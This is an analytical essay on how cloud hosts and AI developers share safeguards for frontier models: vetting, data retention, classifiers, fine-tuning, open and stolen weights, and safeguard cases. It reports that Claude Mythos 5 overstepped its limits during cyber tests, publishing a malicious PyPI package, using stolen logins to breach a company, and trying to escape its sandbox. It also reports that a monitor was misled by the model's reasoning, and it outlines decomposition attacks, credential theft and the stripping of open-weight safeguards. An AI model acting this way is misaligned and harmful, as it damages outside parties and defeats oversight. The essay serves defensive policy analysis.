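A platform that checks each request separately can still count a user's suspicious requests and act when there are too many. This may catch someone who keeps trying jailbreaks, but it may miss a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

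Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the customer is honest. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank's security team is well placed to recognise that the bank didn't make the requests. But if the customer is the attacker, or the attacker works on the security team, a flag only warns the attacker that the misuse has been noticed. OpenAI at least receives a signal itself. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what it learns from a flag, so it is unclear how the company would deal with a malicious customer.

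Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to eligible businesses. In the meantime, it has let some of them use its Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. According to AWS's documentation, this concession ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on these customers' traffic and can withdraw the concession if it finds misuse.

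OpenAI similarly uses stricter filtering in cybersecurity when it retains less data. For customers with zero retention, it blocks individual requests that look suspicious, in addition to the restrictions it applies to other customers. OpenAI also reserves the right to retain flagged content and have staff review it, after notifying the customer in writing, when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore override zero retention in these cases, which matters if a safety argument depends on monitoring.

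Even 30 days of records may not be enough. In Anthropic's main biological scenario, a novice needs help for weeks or months. If an attacker asks for parts of a task on days 1, 40 and 80, a 30-day record will never contain more than one of those requests. A monitor could keep a summary of older activity, but that is also a form of retention, and privacy-conscious customers might object to it too.

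### How well these controls work

No one appears to have published measurements of how often vetting admits someone dangerous. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption from its classifiers, whether by winning approval or by stealing an approved customer's key. It supported this judgement by describing its procedures, but did not disclose how many applicants it had rejected, how many exemptions it had withdrawn or how many keys had leaked. The same report contains detailed results from attacks on the classifiers.

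Stolen credentials are a real problem of unknown size. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some recent misuse had involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, but it did not publish a count. Security teams also watch for "LLMjacking", in which an intruder uses someone else's cloud account to run expensive models. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* is an alert rule for one sign of this, an account newly gaining access to a model. The rule is useful to a company that installs it, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

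Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the copying of its models, which shows that ordinary account checks can fail on a large scale. That figure doesn't measure how well the much stricter checks for exempt or trusted customers work, and no comparable figure exists for those checks.

Little is known about detection delays either. AWS and Microsoft explain how they investigate and suspend accounts, but not how long this usually takes after the first harmful request. OpenAI usually gives an organisation seven days' warning before cutting it off, but that period doesn't measure how long detection takes. An attacker who needed 30 answers and got five a day would finish in six days, before the cutoff, unless OpenAI blocked the individual requests. An attacker who needed help for three months would be much more likely to be caught before finishing.

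If a host suspended 1,000 accounts in a year, its monitoring might be excellent or misuse might be widespread, so the count alone would not show how well the monitoring works. The host would also need to know how many dangerous users it missed. For example, it could have testers pose as attackers, then record how many it caught and how many answers they received before being caught.

### Can vetting replace filtering?

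Anthropic's 2025 policy accepted that a hosting platform's guardrails can sometimes stand in for a model's own safeguards. The company could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". Its examples of such controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, retained logs and an incident response plan. Anthropic did not suggest that an identity check alone would be enough.

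The case for relying on vetting and monitoring instead of a model's own safeguards is strongest for a small group of known organisations. The developer can investigate each one, restrict where its requests come from and notice when its behaviour changes. These users also have the most to gain, since a vaccine laboratory or a security team may need the answers that a classifier would block.

The risk of misuse through approved accounts grows with the number of organisations that have them. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an insider or a thief gets dangerous help through its account, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 4% with 40 organisations (1 − 0.999⁴⁰) and about 98% with 4,000. To get back to 4% with 4,000 organisations, the developer would have to cut each one's risk by a factor of 100. The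 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one.

Even 40 organisations may mean thousands of people. An organisation that passes every check can still employ someone dangerous, so the developer needs to limit access to named staff and keep monitoring them. Zero retention conflicts most directly with this part of vetting. If a customer wants exemption from the classifiers and no outside review of its traffic, the developer has to rely mainly on the customer's honesty and competence.

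Vetting can't replace filtering on platforms with open sign-up. On the main clouds, ordinary customers can use most models with no review of their identity or purpose beyond what opening an account requires, or at most after submitting a form. A host could demand government ID from everyone, which would deter some people and make bans harder to evade. But the novice that biological thresholds describe may have a valid ID, a working credit card and no criminal record.

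A host could go further and require every customer to show a professional need for dangerous knowledge. Most customers have no such need, so the host could no longer sell the model openly. Anthropic and OpenAI already use a better arrangement, in which everyone gets the model with its filters on and vetted users can apply to have some of them relaxed. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on applicants can't prevent all misuse, and uses them alongside its other cyber safeguards.

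## Risks that a hosted filter does not reach

Filters, vetting and abuse monitoring work only on requests made through the host's service, so someone who runs the model elsewhere avoids all three. These controls are also aimed mainly at users who want to cause harm. They offer less protection when the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, or when the dangerous ability is one that honest customers use every day.

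### Three ways to run an open model

With a downloadable model, the customer can often decide whether the host's filter applies. In the classic Foundry portal, Microsoft offers content filtering on endpoints it runs itself, but no built-in filtering on managed compute, where the customer rents dedicated machines to run the model. The portal's Hugging Face collection, which contains hundreds of open models, is available only on managed compute.

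Microsoft suggests that customers who rent its machines connect their applications to its separate filtering service, which costs extra. It can suspend their accounts, but that has no effect on a copy of a model downloaded from the catalogue.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, which limits who can misuse a downloaded copy. Hosts are making large models easier to run. In a newer version of managed compute, the customer picks a model and Microsoft sets up the hardware and keeps the software patched. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) prices each Nvidia H100 chip at $7.91 an hour, so a model that needs eight would cost about $63 an hour. Microsoft's built-in filters don't check this traffic during the preview either. Before listing a model, Microsoft reviews its licence, looks for unsafe code and tests its performance, but it doesn't describe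 a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Why the threshold may need to be lower

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It points out that customer checks, filters and oversight of deployments all require the developer to control access to the model.

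A developer can assess a closed model as customers will receive it, with its refusals and monitors in place. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training. Most attackers wouldn't need to do that training themselves, because once one skilled team has removed the safeguards and published the modified model, anyone with suitable hardware can download it, and the original developer can't recall it.

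The case for a lower threshold is weaker if an equally capable model is already freely available. Tse and colleagues also cite benefits that closed models can't match, such as letting defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems. They recommend weighing these benefits against the added risk and considering a gradual release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Platform guardrails can protect a model during the middle stage, which gives the developer time to find problems. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on whatever protection the weights contain.

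### How long trained safeguards last

That protection has usually been easy to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. It also reports that in outside tests, the best defences have lasted only around several hundred training steps, each of which is one update to the weights.

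In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker trains a model for longer. They applied six defences to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and attacked each combination at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

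One of the defences kept harmfulness low on one model throughout the attack, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. But with Llama 3.1 at the fastest training speed, all six defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to the order of events. The developer must choose a defence before release, usually after testing it against a limited amount of training. The attacker then chooses how long to train. The developer could test against longer attacks, but the attacker could always train for longer still.

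### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data might last longer than refusal training, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a classifier to check some of these documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

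The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the comparison could withstand. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. On a hosted service, a filter might catch that information, so the two protections could complement each other. A downloaded copy has no such filter, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

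In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the main result using the same models. They changed how the weights represent each model, which took little compute and left its answers the same but altered how fast it learned. They then trained the models briefly on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

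| Model after 293 training updates | Score on questions used in training | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, unchanged | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, unchanged | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, after a change that slows learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the questions used in training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little to resist tampering. The scores on new questions support a more cautious conclusion, because the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, though the gap narrowed from almost 15 points to 6. Each figure is an average of only three runs, all far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

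Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to doubt any guarantee based only on missing knowledge. Two sets of weights can contain the same information and give the same answers, yet learn at different speeds. If a guarantee depends only on the information, it has to hold for both:

guaranteed number of updates ≤ number needed by the fastest-learning equivalent version

In one artificial example, a model contains no information about the harmful answers but recovers the ability to give them in a single update. The example doesn't show that real filtered models can recover that quickly, but it does mean that a developer has to measure resistance to many kinds of attack and can't infer it from the absence of dangerous documents from the training data.

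Filtering the training data remains the most promising protection for a downloadable model, but the evidence comes from testing small models on multiple-choice questions. No one has shown that it would keep a model with dangerous capabilities safe after release.

### Fine-tuning on the host's platform

Customers can also change a model's weights without downloading them. Microsoft lets them fine-tune some models on their own data. For open models on managed compute, it advertises both training on examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. With the standard service, only the customer who tuned a model can use it, and they can't download it. Microsoft's filter can therefore still check the traffic, but the tuned model may no longer refuse anything.

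A host could screen the training data for harmful examples. This would catch crude attempts to weaken a model's refusals, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that harmless data can also weaken them by accident. The host therefore also needs to test the tuned model, as Microsoft does before recording a model as deployable. For a model at a capability threshold, those tests would have to cover the relevant weapons and cyberattacks.

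Amazon lists resilience to malicious fine-tuning among its safeguards because customers could otherwise undo its models' alignment training. Its framework doesn't report how much such fine-tuning the models can withstand.

Resilience is easier to achieve on a hosted service than in a downloaded model because the host controls the training. If a defence lasted for 300 training steps, the host could stop each customer at 200 and test the result. The host would have to count steps across all of a customer's training jobs, or the customer could split a long attack into several short ones. Many legitimate customers would need more than 200 steps, so the host would have to raise the limit for those it trusted.

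Microsoft plans to let customers upload their own weights to managed compute. Someone could then remove a model's refusals elsewhere and run it on Microsoft's machines, avoiding any checks on Microsoft's fine-tuning service. To prevent this, Microsoft would need to test uploaded models too, or run a filter that the customer couldn't remove.

A developer measuring a model's abilities should also account for fine-tuning. When Microsoft tests its own models for dangerous capabilities, it may fine-tune them to perform better at the dangerous task, using resources comparable to those of likely attackers. Testing only the original model could underestimate what a customer could produce by fine-tuning it.

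### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can, and the developer may not know the copy exists. This is why Amazon pairs its measures against harmful use with security measures that protect both the weights and the guardrails. An intruder who couldn't copy the model might still be able to switch off its filter.

Microsoft's framework bases a model's security requirements on its risk level without safeguards, so a better filter can't make up for weaker security. If a model reaches the High level for biological weapons and a filter lowers the remaining risk to medium, Microsoft may be able to deploy the model, but it must still protect the weights as those of a High-risk model.

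At the High level, Microsoft aims to stop most cybercrime groups and malicious insiders from stealing a model's weights. It encrypts the weights, limits who can access them, and has testers simulate theft. At the Critical level, it expects to add measures such as hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. If the weights took up 1 terabyte and the connection carried 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice.

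When a host keeps a closed model's weights in its data centres, there is another place someone could steal them from. The developer then depends on the host's security as well as its own, and that security has nothing to do with the content of customers' requests.

### When ordinary work is the dangerous ability

Some thresholds don't concern harmful requests. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research covers a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. The concern is that such a model could speed up the development of others with more dangerous abilities, including the ability to help with weapons.

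Each request would look like normal engineering. An employee might ask a model to fix training code, compare two experiments or use a group of chips more efficiently. Thousands of companies ask for the same things, and a filter would have no reason to block any of them. The danger would come from a system doing all of this work quickly and with little human involvement.

Microsoft's thresholds for "advanced autonomy" show the difficulty. A model is at the medium level if it can do software tasks that take a person a few hours, but needs help with complex errors. It reaches the high level if it can do several days' worth of general work by itself, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. Microsoft must bring a high-level model down to low or medium before deployment, and a filter could do that only by blocking much of the work customers buy the model for.

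Instead of filtering content, a host could limit who uses the model, how much computing power they get or how long its agents run without review. These platform-level guardrails may not cover the most important user, the company that built the model. Amazon's rule requires safeguards before public deployment, but a developer could automate its research using a model it had never released.

### When the model causes the harm

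Microsoft defines loss of control as a model undermining human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It added this risk to its framework in February 2026 but hasn't yet set thresholds for it. Content filters are poorly suited to this risk because the user may have asked for something harmless.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks for open models because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. But they also stress that a developer can't withdraw an open model. If a closed model began to act dangerously, its developer could shut down the service, whereas copies of an open one would keep running.

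Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the models to attack a practice target and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

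Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed this on biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task or had tried to evade oversight, so these incidents fall well short of a full loss of control.

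The models ran without the cyber classifiers that protect Anthropic's released models. Anthropic later found that those classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. They triggered near the start of each session, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A single flag is enough to end a session, and the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns even when given only the models' actions.

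The incidents don't show that filters are useless against a reckless model. But a classifier that reacts to the instructions would have stopped the test even if the model had behaved perfectly. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much, and developers relax similar filters for approved security customers. The protection may therefore be missing where a model has the most opportunity to attack the wrong target.

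A classifier may also miss a model's misbehavior because the user's instructions are harmless. Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. A filter that checked only for harmful requests would have had no grounds to block these tasks for either model.

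Monitors that judge a model's actions are more suitable, but they performed unevenly. One that Anthropic uses in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's actions in another incident. A different monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor added little protection because it repeated the model's own mistake.

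Anthropic had developed exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the rules, but it left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, which it now considers a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. This suggests that the training made a real difference. A host can monitor the actions of another developer's model, but it usually can't retrain the model.

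### Coverage by threshold and hosting case

In the table, "apply" means platform-level guardrails can act on the danger, whether or not they are strong enough. A stolen copy of a closed model belongs in the last column.

| Threshold | Host's own model, or another developer's closed model | Open model on the host's endpoint | Open model on rented machines | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Apply | Partly apply: a blocked user can run the model elsewhere | Partly apply: the host can check accounts, but may run no filter | Do not apply |
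| Cyberattacks | Apply | Partly apply, for the same reason | Partly apply, for the same reason | Do not apply |
| Automated AI research | Partly apply: the host can limit customers, but not a developer's work on its own systems | Partly apply: limits cover only this service | Partly apply: the host can limit computing power | Do not apply |
| Loss of control | Partly apply: monitors can stop some actions | Partly apply: monitors cover only this service | Partly apply: the host can shut down the machines | Do not apply |

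## Proving that safeguards hold on someone else's platform

Anthropic's 2025 standard for models that might help novices make CBRN weapons required the company to document how each model would meet the standard's other criteria even on a partner's cloud platform with different safeguards. Good test results on Anthropic's own service were therefore not enough for a model it also sold through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

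When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic said it had documented internally that its safeguards held on other companies' platforms, but would not share the evidence "for confidentiality reasons". Outsiders could read about thousands of hours of attacks on the company's classifiers, but they couldn't check whether the same classifiers protected the model on Amazon Bedrock.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

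In a companion report that month, Anthropic briefly listed its measures for partners' platforms. Its classifiers and access controls were consistent across platforms, and its bug bounty and searches for leaked jailbreaks didn't depend on the platform. It also monitored stored traffic and repaired jailbreaks on every platform, but with "some technical implementation differences" that it didn't explain. Those differences could matter a lot, since Anthropic can't monitor traffic that a host doesn't let it read.

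Anthropic was more specific about preventing theft of the model's weights. Partners had to match its own security controls, including code review by several people, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders.

Anthropic gave the first description of an actual test in February 2026. It regularly sends identical batches of prompts to AWS, Google Cloud and its own service, then checks that all three block the same content. This is good evidence that the classifiers are switched on and behave alike, but not that they are strong, because a jailbreak that works on all three services would also produce matching results. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts it sends or whether it has ever found a mismatch. It also didn't list Microsoft Foundry, perhaps because it was running Claude for Foundry on its own infrastructure at the time.

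The February report also weakened two of the earlier claims. Anthropic had given less priority to monitoring stored traffic for biological misuse because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It had also taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately, although it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025.

Slow repairs could be a bigger problem on a host's platform if the host has to install each one. Suppose Anthropic needs 10 days to repair a public jailbreak and the host needs another 5 to install the repair, so the jailbreak works on that platform for 15 days. To stay within Anthropic's estimate of one day in every five to ten, new jailbreaks could appear only once every 75 to 150 days, instead of every 50 to 100.

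### The route nobody checked

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that its comparison of platforms could not have caught. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. The gap involved about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem.

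Anthropic later had a Claude model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

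The test prompts went to the three main services, so they never passed through the contractors' platforms. An average block rate would also have hidden the gap. If a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests on 99% of traffic and is off for the rest, it still blocks 98% overall, but an attacker who finds the unprotected route gets every answer.

The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them without needing a jailbreak. The contractors' platforms were part of Anthropic's own operations. A cloud host adds more interfaces, regions and account types, and the developer controls fewer of them.

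### Who runs the safeguards

A developer and a host can divide the work in several ways, and the division determines how much of the developer's evidence still applies:

- **The developer's classifiers run inside the host's service.** Test results for the classifiers carry over if the host uses the same version on every request. Somebody still has to test the installation.
- **The host forwards requests to the developer.** The developer's results carry over most directly, because the same system produces the answers. The developer may lack the host's information about the customer.
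- **The host relies on its own guardrails.** Only the evidence about the model itself carries over, such as how often it refuses.

The main routes to Claude and OpenAI's models differ in who blocks requests and who can look at them afterwards.

| Route | Blocking of dangerous requests | Review of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's classifiers, which it compares with those on its own service | AWS stores and reviews traffic for the most capable models and does not share it with Anthropic |
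| Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic's classifiers, compared in the same way; Google adds an image classifier for child sexual abuse material | Anthropic requires retention for its most capable models |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic operates the model, with its own safeguards | Anthropic's staff can review flagged content |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft runs the models and applies its content filters | Microsoft, which does not make prompts available to OpenAI |
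| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS runs the interface; a classifier flags some traffic | AWS, which does not share retained traffic with OpenAI |

Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud is the closest example of a developer's classifiers running inside a host's service, although AWS doesn't say who operates the classifiers that block answers. Foundry at first forwarded requests to Anthropic. Customers can now choose Azure's infrastructure, but Anthropic still runs the model.

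The arrangement can also vary within one cloud. AWS offered Claude Fable 5 both on Bedrock and through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself, as it does for its direct customers. Two AWS customers can therefore use the same model while different organisations monitor for misuse.

Fable 5's classifiers especially need to work on every route, because if a host failed to run them, its ordinary customers would in effect have Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted customers may use. AWS describes Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable's limits. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did.

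OpenAI's position on other companies' clouds is harder to establish. AWS mentions a classifier that flags traffic to OpenAI's models but doesn't say who made it or which dangers it covers. Microsoft's content filters have no category for biological weapons. OpenAI would need to show that its biological monitor, or something equally good, runs on either cloud before arguing that a model above the biological threshold is safe there. Some of OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-6 Astra read the model's internal activity, so the company running the model would have to build them into its own system.

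Monitoring of Claude may become more uniform across cloud platforms. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for customers who want to keep their own records, to work the same way on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and Anthropic would run the detection on all three. But the system is only for eligible businesses, so monitoring of other customers could still vary by host.

### A platform that replaces both refusals and classifiers

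Anthropic already relies almost entirely on a platform's controls in one unusual case. It offers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on AWS's Secret and Top Secret networks without requiring its biological classifiers, and has trained the model to refuse less. In February 2026, the main version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic otherwise protects under the ASL-3 standard.

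The protection comes from requiring users to hold a US security clearance, which involves initial and continuing checks, and to access the model only through isolated government networks from approved locations. Anthropic is willing to serve any number of authorised users, and notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

This is a real example of platform-level guardrails replacing safeguards in the weights, but it is a poor guide to ordinary cloud hosting, because no commercial host vets its customers as thoroughly as a government vets applicants for a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic also found that the model went along with misuse in more cases than Anthropic had intended. If a cleared user turned out to be dangerous, little in the model or around it would stop the first harmful answer.

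### Who is answerable

Anthropic's policy applies to Claude wherever a partner sells it, but the hosts' own frameworks don't normally cover other developers' models. So no host has promised, under its own framework, that Claude will meet a capability threshold's requirements on its cloud. Anthropic is responsible for meeting those requirements, even though a host such as AWS may hold much of the evidence about whether the safeguards are working.

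The contracts that would settle the details are mostly private. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked Microsoft what data Anthropic kept when customers used Claude through Foundry. A Microsoft moderator described a "shared-responsibility model" in which Anthropic processed the prompts and answers, and Microsoft handled identity, billing and management of the interface. The rules were spread across both companies' data terms and a commercial agreement that might contain unpublished provisions. The moderator said no single document fully described how long data was kept.

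That was an informal answer from April 2026, and the hosting options have since changed. Still, if a customer can't find out from public terms how long a host keeps its prompts, an outsider is unlikely to learn whether the host must run a particular classifier, report an outage or withdraw a model on request.

Public terms and documentation also make customers responsible for some of the safety work. Microsoft, for example, documents the remaining risks of its own frontier models and expects companies building products on them to evaluate and reduce some of those risks. This documentation can help an honest business design a safer product, but it doesn't stop an attacker who opens an account.

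European law puts the main duty on the model's "provider", which is normally the company that developed it and placed it on the market. The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The provider must also give technical information to companies that build the model into their own systems. A company that modifies a model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, the same fraction Microsoft uses in its framework. Selling access to another company's unmodified model doesn't meet that test.

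### The case for sharing responsibility

Hosts have good reasons for dividing safeguard work with developers. Microsoft argues that many risks depend on how customers use a model and on local laws and norms. The host knows who pays for an account and which other models that customer uses, while the developer knows most about the model's dangerous abilities.

A host can also examine the developer's work, which gives the developer an additional well-equipped critic that it wouldn't have if it ran everything itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that research by Amazon had prompted the US government's order against the two models in June 2026. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's findings, and Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards.

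The danger is that each company does its own part and nobody checks the whole system. Suppose a developer supplies a classifier and the host installs it. Six months later the host adds a new interface without installing the classifier there, because its engineers assume it comes with the model. The developer keeps testing the old interface, where the classifier still works. The new interface runs unprotected, although neither company has knowingly broken a promise.

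Sharing the work is therefore safe only if one company answers for the result. The developer is the natural choice, since its own framework and European law already give it the main duty. It would need a contract that lets it test every route, learn promptly about changes and outages, and stop the service. Asking partners to commit to good behaviour is a weaker protection, because somebody still has to check that they keep the commitment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after Claude models broke into real systems during outside tests, the company asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices.

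### The steps of a safeguard case

A safeguard case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk remaining after all the safeguards is acceptable. Anthropic made one in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. It identified the most likely ways a model could help someone acquire and use a CBRN weapon, and argued that its safeguards put "significant obstacles" in the way. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could yet put a reliable figure on the risk.

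For a model on a cloud platform, the argument needs six steps:

1. **Threat model.** Describe the attackers, the help they need and how long they need it.
2. **Barrier.** Name the control that stops them and explain why it should work.
3. **Product test.** Attack the service that customers actually use, through every route they can take.
4. **Customer settings.** Repeat the test with the weakest settings an unvetted customer can choose.
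5. **Monitoring.** Explain how somebody would find out that the barrier had failed.
6. **Withdrawal.** State in advance what would end access, who decides and how quickly the host must act.

The steps depend on one another. Even an excellent test doesn't show that the safeguards hold if it tests the wrong barrier, and a promise to withdraw the model after a failure has no effect if nobody would notice the failure.

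Suppose a developer has a model that could guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon over three months. The developer wants to sell it on another company's cloud, where anyone can open an account. In one version, the model has no reliable refusals and the host supplies only its default content filters. In the other, the developer trains the model to refuse, and a biological classifier checks every request and answer. Customers can't switch the classifier off, and only vetted organisations can get an exemption.

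| Step | Default cloud filters only | Refusal training, fixed biological classifier and vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Holds | Holds |
| Barrier | Fails: no filter targets this danger | Plausible for a novice who needs months of help |
| Product test | Would expose the missing barrier | Fails until someone attacks the model on this host |
| Customer settings | Fails: customers can loosen the filters or, on some clouds, leave them off | Holds if no route or account type escapes the classifier |
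| Monitoring | Weak: general abuse checks may miss calm technical questions | Incomplete if the developer can't see the host's traffic |
| Withdrawal | Possible, but there are grounds to withdraw on the first day | Holds if the contract gives the developer this power |

### Where each version breaks down

With default filters alone, the argument fails because the developer can't name a barrier that would reliably stop the novice. A politely worded laboratory question can pass the violence filter, and a larger test would only measure that failure more precisely. Abuse monitoring might eventually catch the novice, but only after the model had given dangerous answers.

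The stronger version has a believable barrier, because attacks on similar classifiers have taken skilled people many hours. It still fails at the product test if all the evidence comes from the developer's own service, but this failure is much easier to repair. The developer can list every interface, region and account type on the host's cloud and send the same dangerous prompts through each. Skilled testers must then try to break the service, since real attackers won't limit themselves to prompts the developer has thought of.

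The developer also has to repeat the work when something changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, to reconsider the argument before the company offered a model on a new kind of product or allowed new access such as fine-tuning. If something weakened the argument after release, the officer had 30 days to investigate and correct the problem. That is a third of our novice's three-month project, so a host's contract should set a much shorter deadline for restoring a classifier that stops running.

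Monitoring is the hardest step to complete. If a safeguard case had relied on Anthropic's analysts reading the Bedrock traffic that AWS originally shared, it would have become wrong when AWS took over the review, even though the model and its classifiers hadn't changed. Anthropic would then have had to show that AWS's reviewers could recognise the same biological threats, or find another way to get the warning signs it needed.

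Vetting leaves a smaller gap. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show a need. The hypothetical developer should copy that rule, and the host would have to enforce it for each person, not just each account.

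Withdrawal is the step with the best precedent. InfoQ noted that other Claude models stayed available when AWS cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request, so a host can remove one dangerous model without shutting down the rest of its business. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 on its own services before restoring it on the three clouds. But a government order prompted the withdrawal, so it doesn't show how a host would respond if the developer alone wanted to withdraw a profitable model over a suspected jailbreak. The contract should settle that before launch, for example by requiring the host to suspend access whenever the classifier stops running or a universal jailbreak goes unfixed for more than a few days.
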